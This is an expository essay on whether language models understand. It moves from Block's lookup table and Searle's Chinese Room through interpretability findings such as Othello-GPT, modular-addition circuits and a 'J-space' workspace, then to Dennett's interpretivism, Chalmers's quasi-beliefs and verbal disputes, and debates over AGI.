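Block didn't think the table's size mattered, because he was arguing about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to converse sensibly, his machine would be intelligent whether or not anyone could build it. But the size can matter to someone asking what counts as evidence of intelligence. Since no real machine can work like Block's, anything that passes a long and varied test must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies. Block could accept that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence while denying that the two are the same.

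A critic might redefine intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly without an impossibly large memory. That excludes the lookup table, but it also concedes most of Block's point, because how much memory a machine uses is a fact about its inner workings.

Sceptics often compare language models to Block's machine. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) reply that LLMs memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. They also warn against assuming that a model trained to predict words does nothing else. A student who studies chemistry only to pass exams may still learn some chemistry. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out what it has learned.

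### The Chinese Room

John Searle (1980) had already imagined a different system that passes a conversation test without understanding. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do.

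Critics replied that the man is only part of the system. The whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work without the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer relies on our intuitions about a man with an enormous program in his head, and it isn't obvious that we should trust them.

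Block objected to one way of producing the answers, and his argument leaves open that a better kind of program could be intelligent. Searle's objection applies to every program, because he thought understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. He would give the same verdict whether the rulebook copied Block's table or simulated each step in a Chinese speaker's reasoning.

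If Block is right, researchers could discover whether a language model has the right kind of process by looking inside it. Searle's argument implies that no computation they found there could show that the model understands.

### Fair comparisons

Block's machine succeeds at conversation without being intelligent. Systems can also fail at tasks they are able to do, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people comparing humans with machines tend to forget this. He asked for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put similar limits on both sides or adapt the task to each. For example, an image-recognition program may label a picture that looks like television static as an armadillo. The program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say "static". When researchers gave people some of the program's labels and asked which one it had chosen,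 people picked the right label more often than chance would predict. The original comparison had exaggerated a real difference between people and the program.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses language models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks, which in this case might be "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues think the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. They add that people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah.

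Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging a machine's competence by standards that suit only humans. One form of the bias is to treat every failure as a lack of competence. A model may fail because the test also demands something irrelevant, because it could not do enough computation, or because another process inside it interfered. Researchers can sometimes remove the irrelevant demand. To test a model's grammar, for instance, they can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, instead of asking it whether a sentence is grammatical.

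The other form of the bias is to dismiss a success because the machine achieved it in an unfamiliar way. A critic who says that a model can't really add because it doesn't add as people do has made the human method part of the definition of adding. Some unfamiliar methods do deserve dismissal, but because they are unreliable rather than because they are strange. The horse Hans answered arithmetic questions by watching people's heads, which failed when nobody present knew the answer. Knowing a model's method helps us tell whether it is more like adding or more like watching heads.

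### How a model adds 36 and 59

Bonard doubted in 2024 that anyone could find this out by studying a modern network. Programmers specify how the network learns, not what steps it then takes, and the result is too complicated to read the way Weizenbaum could read ELIZA. Bonard also pointed out that we don't need to understand how people's brains work to know that they can communicate. A follower of Block could reply that we can rely on behaviour when judging other people because they are built like us, and language models aren't.

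Researchers in interpretability have since made some of the steps visible. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as a number ending in 6, and for circuits, which are the parts of a network that cause a particular behaviour. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method called circuit tracing. For a single prompt, it maps which features contributed to the answer and how they affected one another. The researchers can then change a feature in the model and check whether the answer changes as the map predicts.

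*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes what this method revealed when Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59. Several processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that its last digit was 5. A third, which tracked the last two digits, gave 95. Each process raised the scores of the answers that fitted its result, and 95 scored highest. Even without the third process, the rough estimate and the final digit would have pointed to 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

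Claude recalls facts in a similar way. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" activate a pathway that favours sports in general, including football. The name activates another pathway that favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these show that LLMs have three kinds of understanding. They start from a view common among philosophers that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

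Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", to descriptions in other languages, and to photographs. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge, so it isn't a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks. The feature also affects what Claude says. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

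Beckmann and Queloz use the term "state-of-the-world understanding" for connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of those facts as they change. The best evidence for it comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. It saw only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. In Othello, a player captures an opponent's discs by trapping them between two of her own, and the captured discs change colour, so nobody can tell who owns a square just from who last played there. The researchers withheld from training every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still made legal moves in them.

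To find out how, the researchers trained small programs called probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but they were complicated enough that they might have been working out the board rather than reading it from the model. Another team then succeeded with much simpler probes, trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move rather than whether it was black or white. When both teams altered the model's internal record of the board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it must have been using the record.

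Principled understanding connects many facts under one rule. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a tiny network that learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

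When researchers studied the network, they found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. It scores each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* roughly like this:

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then zero or a full turn. With *k* = 1, however, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turned 30 times as fast, the same wrong answer would score about −0.1. Each fast circle also gives high scores to some answers that are far from the right one, but the scores from the other circles offset these.

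The researchers then disabled different parts of the network at different points in its training. They found that it had learned the general method before its scores on new sums became nearly perfect, which happened only as the memorised answers faded. For a while, memorisation kept this ability from showing fully in the scores, which is the kind of interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Someone who looked only at the scores would have dated the ability too late.

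Othello-GPT and the clock network are toy models, and Beckmann and Queloz caution against assuming that a model which tracks 64 squares could track the whole world. But researchers have found that large models also do ordinary addition partly by tracking remainders. Beckmann and Queloz were less confident that models could discover a new principle after training, because models then did badly on the ARC puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this doubt is out of date, though a score doesn't show how a model worked out the rules.

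### Unspoken words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) makes a more ambitious claim. It first points out that your brain adjusts your posture without your noticing, while you can describe and control a plan to go shopping. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in the brain outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read.

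Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change in the model's activity at one layer affects what it is likely to say, either immediately or later:

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activity at layer *l* while the model processes word *t*, and *t*′ is the same word or a later one. E is the average over positions in a thousand texts, which removes effects peculiar to one text. Researchers use the result to translate the activity at any moment into a short list of words that the model is disposed to output, whether or not it outputs them. They call the part of the activity that consists of these words the J-space.

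In one experiment, researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the sentence, the model's J-space contained "nine" in some layers and then "seven" in later ones. A behavioural evaluation would have recorded only that the model copied the sentence correctly.

They also asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. It would have said soccer, but when they replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, it said rugby. To check whether the effect depended on the J-space, they split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in activity, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.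 When they also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space, the 5% fell to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space performs many of the functions of a global workspace. They don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic invited experts to reply to the paper and published their responses alongside it as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The experts were mostly impressed. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, called the finding a landmark but listed differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, and nobody has fully demonstrated this in Claude. The brain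 also sustains the contents of its workspace with loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word. The J-space also seemed to hold too much, with about 25 concepts at a time compared with three or four items in human working memory, although later analyses suggested that those concepts amount to about six distinct ideas.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, were unsure about parts of the case for a workspace. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model anyone can download. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on another open model and concluded that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

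### Reasoning or a trick?

Jonas and Mira could look at the same diagram of how Claude adds 36 and 59 and agree about every part of the mechanism, but still disagree about whether it is a collection of tricks or a way of adding. Similarly, two visitors to Green's Disneyland could find the cause of an earthquake there and still disagree about whether the earthquake was fake.

Beckmann and Queloz take their standard for deciding whether a model understands from a theory that understanding consists in grasping connections, so a mechanism that connects many cases counts in the model's favour. They say that the evidence undermines the sceptics only when combined with a theory of understanding. This claim is very close to the first premise of Green's argument. Searle could accept all their findings and still say that nothing in the model understands anything.

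Two groups of experts who replied to Gurnee and colleagues studied the same mechanism but reached different conclusions, largely because their theories differ. Dehaene and Naccache believe that being conscious of something consists of having it in the workspace, so they conclude that Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness. Butlin and his colleagues distinguish access to information from experience. They consider the J-space the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability has found in an LLM, but they remain very uncertain whether any experience accompanies it.

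Beckmann and Queloz's standard is hard to apply to a whole model, even for people who accept it, because models contain what the pair call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some recite memorised text, some exploit shallow patterns, and some implement general methods. Several may contribute to a single answer. Researchers have partly separated these mechanisms by removing the connections in a model that matter to only a few inputs. The model then recited less and became worse at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

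Some models contain a sound method of reasoning that doesn't always determine their answers. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logic of arguments like "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits." But other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and they can override the circuit. The model is less likely to accept that some apples are institutions, even when this follows from the premises that all apples are "vegetations" and all "vegetations" are institutions. It may be most accurate to say that part of this model reasons.

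Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture gives us less reason to trust models than people, because people, who also take shortcuts, can notice this and look for a few principles that explain many things. That is true of scientists at their best, but plenty of people get through a day's arithmetic with half-remembered tables and rough estimates, and we don't usually say they can't add. Anyone who thinks relying on shortcuts disqualifies a model has to explain why it doesn't disqualify most people.

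### What a mechanism predicts

The people who studied these models could often make progress without settling such questions, because they could test what a proposed mechanism implied about a model's behaviour. If the clock network had only memorised its training examples, it should fail on sums it hasn't seen. If it adds angles, it should succeed on nearly all 12,769 possible sums, but that gives us no reason to expect it to add on a clock with 100 hours. Jonas and Mira could agree on both predictions while using "understands" differently.

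Testers who understand a model's mechanisms also have a better idea of where to look for failures. If they know that plausibility can override logic in a model, they can test it on valid arguments with absurd premises. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are good enough by then, so late positions are a good place to look for mistakes. Inspecting BERT might likewise have revealed its reliance on giveaway words.

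In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency. But when they had it continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. A single score for "knowing what language this is" would have hidden the difference between answering questions about the language and continuing to write in it. Researchers can discover such divisions without a complete list of mental kinds, though the parts of a model that serve a particular ability may not match any category in human psychology.

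Inspection can sometimes settle a dispute outright. Before anyone looked inside Othello-GPT, one person might have said that it tracked the board and another that it only knew which moves tend to follow which. These views implied different results if researchers altered the model's internal record of the board. When researchers did so, the model chose the moves that the first view predicted. This was a factual dispute, like the one about the horse Hans.

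Inspecting a network's inner workings can also mislead. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so researchers train a second program to separate them. This program can find features that look meaningful even in a network whose connections are random. Beckmann and Queloz admit that the theory of overlapping features may itself be wrong, and compare it to the caloric theory of heat, which was useful but wrong. To guard against such mistakes, researchers change a feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, so they still depend on behavioural tests.

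Researchers could test Jonas's claim that people build a mental model of causes when they follow an argument and LLMs don't. If they found such a model inside an LLM and showed that the LLM's answers depended on it, Jonas would have to give up part of his claim. If they found nothing like it, Mira might not change her mind, because she cares only whether the process does the same job. To persuade her, they would have to find a mechanism that predicts failures on arguments nobody has tried yet, and then show that the LLM fails on them.

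## The case that no further fact is in dispute

Suppose researchers look for a mechanism of that sort and don't find one. Mira and Jonas now agree about every answer the model will give and every step it takes to reach each answer. Mira still says the model understands arguments, and Jonas still says it doesn't. Some philosophers think Mira and Jonas now have no further fact to disagree about.

One route to this conclusion is interpretivism, the view that a system has beliefs or understanding if attributing them to it predicts and explains its behaviour well. An interpretivist would say that Jonas is wrong, because treating the model as something that understands arguments works, and understanding consists in nothing more. The other route is the verbal diagnosis, which holds that Mira and Jonas mean different things by "understands", so each of them may be right. Someone can accept the verbal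 diagnosis without having any theory of understanding, and an interpretivist needn't think that anyone is confused about a word, though people often treat the two views as one.

### The intentional stance

If you throw a brick at a man, he will probably duck. You can predict this because you know he'll see the brick and won't want it to hit him. A physicist who tried to predict it by following the light from the brick into the man's eye, and the signals through his nerves to his muscles, would never finish.

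Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, people use physics. In the design stance, they rely on what the thing was designed or set to do, as when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven because somebody set it for seven. In the intentional stance, they treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Each move, from physics to design to beliefs, saves work but leads to more mistakes.

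Dennett thought that to have beliefs is to be predictable in this way. On his account, beliefs are patterns in what a creature does and is disposed to do, and they needn't be separate objects in its head like cells or viruses. Many philosophers thought this was an evasion, because they held that beliefs either exist or are a convenient fiction.

### Why patterns aren't fictions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Someone sending the picture to a friend can list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or send the rule. If a few dots are the wrong colour, the sender can add a list of exceptions. Nine exceptions take about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out one of 900 dots. The saving shrinks as the number of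 errors grows, and disappears if each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, bars in an image would be a real pattern even if a creature with different eyes never noticed them.

His next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Under this rule, certain groups of five cells, which players call gliders, crawl diagonally across the grid, although no cell ever moves and the rule doesn't mention gliders.

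Someone could in principle build a computer out of gliders and similar objects, and program it to play chess against itself. By one estimate, a machine of this sort that could also copy itself would take up about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide. An observer could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks. Or she could look at the position and work out white's best move. This would take far less work, though she would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. Nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, yet an observer who knew about every cell could still miss that the machine was playing chess. In the same way, Jonas can't rule out beliefs in a language model merely by describing its arithmetic.

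Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A bus's centre of gravity isn't made of anything, but a designer who ignores it may build a bus that topples on corners. He contrasts this with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, a point that is just as well defined but has no use in any science. If we call centres of gravity real because they help us describe real forces, we can call beliefs real for a similar reason.

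The philosopher Richard Rorty suspected that everyday psychology seems successful only because its practitioners encourage one another to think so. Dennett replied that this is true of astrology. No one has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers see, "but only by selling the patterns to others". But people who predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires are regularly right. Beliefs also have measurable effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by will come to believe that lunch is free.

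Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour comes from matching structures in the brain, written in the language of thought. Dennett thought that the pattern could arise without such structures, just as the shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics though the bird contains no statement of them. He claimed only that Fodor's position went far beyond the evidence, not that he had refuted it.

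Interpretivists need good tests as much as anyone does. The description "BERT understands arguments" predicted that BERT would still do well after researchers removed the giveaway words, while "BERT reacts to words like 'not'" correctly predicted that it wouldn't. Interpretivists disagree with Jonas only when he accepts that one description predicts best and then asks whether it is also true.

### Two theories of Ella

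Sometimes neither of two competing descriptions is better. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each worked out what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Their theories mostly agree, but Brown might bet that she'll order the steak when Jones bets on the lobster. When either of them loses, he treats the result as noise. Suppose that both do well over many years, and that neither can use the other's successes to improve his own theory. Dennett thinks that no deeper fact then makes one theory of Ella's beliefs true and the other mistaken.

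The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which report the same temperature in different ways. Dennett thought this made the matter look too easy, because switching scales never changes what weather anyone expects, while Brown and Jones expect different lunches. They have a factual dispute about each meal, but Dennett thought there was no further fact about Ella's real beliefs for them to dispute.

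The same could happen with a language model. One evaluator might say that it understands fractions but is careless, and another that it follows a few recipes that usually work. More testing will help if one evaluator starts to predict the model's behavior better, or if the other has to make increasingly strained excuses, which Dennett accepts as a way of refuting an interpretation. If neither happens, an interpretivist has no reason to think that some undiscovered test would settle the dispute.

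### What interpretivists must say about Block's machine

Block's machine, which looks up replies its programmers have already approved, is as easy to predict from the intentional stance as a person is. If having beliefs is just being predictable in this way, the machine believes what it types. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita similarly objects that interpretivism attributes mental states to AI in general too freely. Goldstein and Levinstein use a stricter standard in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examining a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

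An interpretivist can point out that nobody could build the lookup table. That was a good reply when the question was what counts as evidence of intelligence, but it's a poor one here because interpretivism is a theory of what belief is, and such a theory should give the right answer about imaginary machines too. She could instead say that the machine does have beliefs, which most people will find very hard to accept. Or she could add that the behaviour must come from the right kind of process, which is what Block argued.

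### Useful to whom?

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply a pragmatist version of Dennett's idea to chatbots. They point out that nobody can observe understanding directly in other people either. When we see a woman running towards a bus stop, we suppose she wants to catch the bus and expect her to wave at the driver. We attribute the desire to her because doing so is useful.

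Attributing mental states to a language model can be useful in the same way. It helps a user phrase a request, work out what the model expects next, or explain to a colleague that it has confused one thing with another. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that whether we attribute understanding to something depends on the practical value of doing so, regardless of whether the thing actually has understanding. Dennett doesn't go that far, since he treats usefulness as a sign that the pattern is really there.

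The value of attributing mental states also depends on who is doing it. Engineers landing a rover on Mars do better with physics than with talk of what the rover wants. Scientists who study language models may decline to say the models have beliefs, because they want a simple, broad theory that fits other findings about mental states and the brain. A user and a scientist can therefore answer the same question differently without either being wrong. Van Dijk and colleagues add that they are explaining why people attribute mental states to models, not recommending it.

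Pragmatists face the problem that a false belief can be useful. Van Dijk and colleagues mention chatbots that act as virtual friends or impersonate dead relatives, and suggest that the consolation they bring could count as practical value, though they don't recommend such uses. Imagine a widow who takes comfort in thinking that a chatbot remembers her wedding. If comfort is enough to justify a belief, hers is justified even if it leads her to expect things that the chatbot can't do, and so is a comforting belief in astrology. A pragmatist could insist that only predictive value counts, but some popular attributions would fail that standard, and the pragmatist would have returned to Dennett's position.

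### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief" for people who want to use the intentional stance without arguing about it. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something with the belief. Interpretivists give the same condition for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief", which leaves open whether language models have beliefs.

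Suppose a model is writing a program for a Linux computer but keeps using commands that work only on Windows. An engineer says the model quasi-believes it is writing for Windows, and corrects it. A colleague who thinks language models have no beliefs can accept both the explanation and the correction. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful for saying, for example, that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare.

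Chalmers argues that a core of consistency is enough for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to a model, even if it sometimes states a fact in reply to one question and denies it when someone rewords the question. He thinks the model lacks quasi-beliefs in the areas where it is inconsistent. Evaluators can find out how large the core is by rewording questions. They also have to decide what they are describing, because Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, two conversations with the same model could involve two quasi-believers, and an evaluator who averaged their answers might describe neither.

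A critic could object that the word "quasi-belief" only postpones the question of whether language models have beliefs. The engineer never needs to answer that question, but someone who thinks we should respect a system's wishes only if they are real desires can't decide what to do just from learning that it has quasi-desires. The word also makes it easy to slip from "whether or not these are real beliefs" to "these aren't real beliefs", which Chalmers's definition doesn't imply.

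### Going whole hog

Philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever see no need for the prefix. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. In outline, their argument has three steps:

1. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France. We can observe that it understands the question and answers it.
2. Mental states come in networks. Answering a question involves knowing something, for example, and knowing something involves believing it.
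3. By following these connections from what we observe, we can conclude that ChatGPT has the full range of beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions.

They take no position on whether it is conscious.

Much of their book is about bad reasons for resisting the argument. One is to describe how a language model works and add the word "just", as in "it's just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but that doesn't make him just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is valuable although it is made of dyed cotton and linen. Another mistake is to treat poor performance as proof that there is no mind. Small children make things up and wander off mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories would be unfair to decide we were mindless because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

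An interpretivist says what having a belief consists in and then checks whether ChatGPT qualifies. Cappelen and Dever offer no such theory, and they insist that their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism either. They treat ChatGPT's behaviour as evidence of understanding, much as scratching is evidence that a dog has an itch, whatever itches turn out to be. So they think Mira and Jonas still disagree about a matter of fact, namely whether the model understands, and that Jonas is wrong.

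The first step is weak because it treats ChatGPT's understanding of the question as something we can observe, and Jonas disputes that ChatGPT understands it. Cappelen and Dever deny that they are assuming what they need to prove, and argue that anyone who rejects such observations will end up rejecting what we observe about other people too. But von Osten thought he could observe his horse adding, and careful tests showed that he was wrong.

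A sceptic can also follow the connections between mental states in the opposite direction. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the view that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions for their words to mean anything, although readers can still learn true things from the outputs. Someone who accepts this can agree that answering a question requires intentions, and conclude that ChatGPT never answered but only produced text that reads like an answer. Agreement about the connections therefore doesn't settle whether to start from the claim that ChatGPT answers questions or from the claim that it lacks intentions.

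Grzankowski and colleagues defend the more modest view that if a conversational partner is coherent and knowledgeable, we have a reason to attribute mental states to it until we find a reason not to. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who said that if a lifelong pen pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind just for that reason. But they would extend this treatment only to undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, and would be more careful about consciousness. This seems right as a starting point. Von Osten's first impression of Hans was reasonable, but he should have given it up after the experiments.

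### Banning the word

The philosopher William James described people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel is on a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree, it keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James said that the man does go round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. Once the people arguing have made this distinction, they have nothing left to disagree about.

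Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression. To find out whether a dispute is like this, he recommends the method of elimination:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. See whether the parties can find something in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that would at least partly settle the original dispute.
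3. If they can, the dispute was more than verbal. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. If he and a biologist stop using the word "fish", they have nothing left to disagree about. But if Ishmael also thought that whales had gills, they would still disagree without the word, and they could settle the matter by cutting a whale open. Whether "Do language models understand?" is a verbal question therefore depends on what the people arguing about it already agree on.

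A verbal dispute can still matter. Two people may agree about everything a prisoner suffered and differ only about whether to call it torture, and a court will have to decide. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. That is good advice when no practical decision depends on the word, but people drafting laws still have to settle what the word covers.

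### Doing without "understands"

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations. EQUATION uses the formula

*d* = ½*gt*²

where *d* is the distance, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding because it scored higher. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION, because it captures how distance depends on time.

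If the two scientists stopped using the word "understanding", they would still agree about the scores and about how both programs work. They would probably agree about new cases too. For example, if the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives about 31 metres. It's hard to find anything left for them to argue about except which program to use for which job.

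The dispute about language models is messier because people may mean several things by "understands". Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes people who look for competent behaviour from those who require the right inner organisation and those who require a connection to the world through perception or action. Chen and colleagues make similar distinctions and add subjective experience. If Mira and Jonas give up the word, they could ask instead whether the model has each of these things.

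| Replacement question | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| Will the model succeed on new kinds of case? | Yes, by trying them |
| Does it contain a model of the subject, and do its answers depend on that? | Often, by looking inside, altering what is there and seeing whether the answers change |
| How is it connected to the things it talks about? | Partly, by examining its training data, sensors and actions |
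| Does it experience anything when it follows an argument? | Not by any method that people agree on |

Jonas said earlier that people who follow an argument build a mental model of causes and that LLMs do something else. He can restate that claim without the word "understands", so part of his dispute with Mira is not about what the word means. Researchers know how to investigate this kind of question, as they did when they looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT.

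A language model may know lemons only from text, while a robot has squeezed some. Mira and Jonas can list every connection each system has to lemons and agree on the list. They can also test whether adding a camera helps a model answer questions about lemons. Jonas may still say that without the right connection the model's words have no meaning. They should then stop using the word "meaning" as well, and see whether he expects the model to make any mistake that Mira doesn't expect, or thinks it lacks some experience. If he does neither, he may only be telling her how he uses the word.

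Banning the word also clarifies their ontological dispute, which was about whether the process inside the model is the same kind as the one inside a person. If we call the two processes the same psychological kind, we should expect discoveries about one to hold for the other. For example, an extra premise might slow people down and make models less accurate, or training to spot one fallacy might protect both people and models against a second. Mira should expect many parallels like these and Jonas should expect few, and they can test this. The results won't decide how many parallels are enough, but this approach replaces "Is it really the same process?" with a question they can investigate.

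### Words that resist

Some disputes don't seem verbal even though people can't restate them without the disputed word. Instead of asking whether a system is conscious, someone could ask whether it has experiences, or whether it feels like anything to be that system, but these are the same question in other words. If those phrases are ruled out too, only questions about behaviour and inner mechanisms remain, and both parties may already agree on the answers. Even so, most people who disagree about whether a crab feels pain think that one of them is wrong about the crab.

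Chalmers suggests that some concepts are "bedrock", meaning that we can't explain them in simpler terms, and that disputes about them can be genuine even though nobody can restate them. Consciousness and the moral "ought" are two candidates. He treats this part of his theory as more speculative than the rest. If there are bedrock concepts, a dispute can fail the third step of his method without being verbal.

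Jonas might use this to argue that understanding is bedrock too. We should be suspicious of that move, because it would protect his position from every possible test. Banning the word "understands" also has a different effect from banning "conscious". People immediately start to talk about new cases, explanations and inner models, and they usually accept that the answers bear on what they were asking. Searle would say that all of these leave something out, because the man in the Chinese Room could pass every test and still have no idea what the characters mean. But much of the example's force comes from imagining what it is like to be that man. If that is what the other questions leave out, it belongs under the question about experience, and Jonas doesn't need a second bedrock concept.

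The view that the dispute is verbal therefore has one serious weakness. It accounts for most arguments about understanding, but people whose real concern is experience will feel that it doesn't address their question.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

The same method works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Nguyen collects verdicts that seem impossible to reconcile. Researchers who tested GPT-4 thought it could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that today's language models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that current systems aren't as smart as a household cat. Other critics say a system that needs so much training isn't intelligent, however well it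 performs.

Nguyen thinks these people are judging different things, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency, but using one word for all of them. He says the debates would be more precise if English had a separate word for each.

In 2026 the argument turned to whether AGI was already here. A comment in *Nature* argued that it was, and critics replied. The claim returned in September with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with another. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. The newspaper *Expansión* reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that it was.

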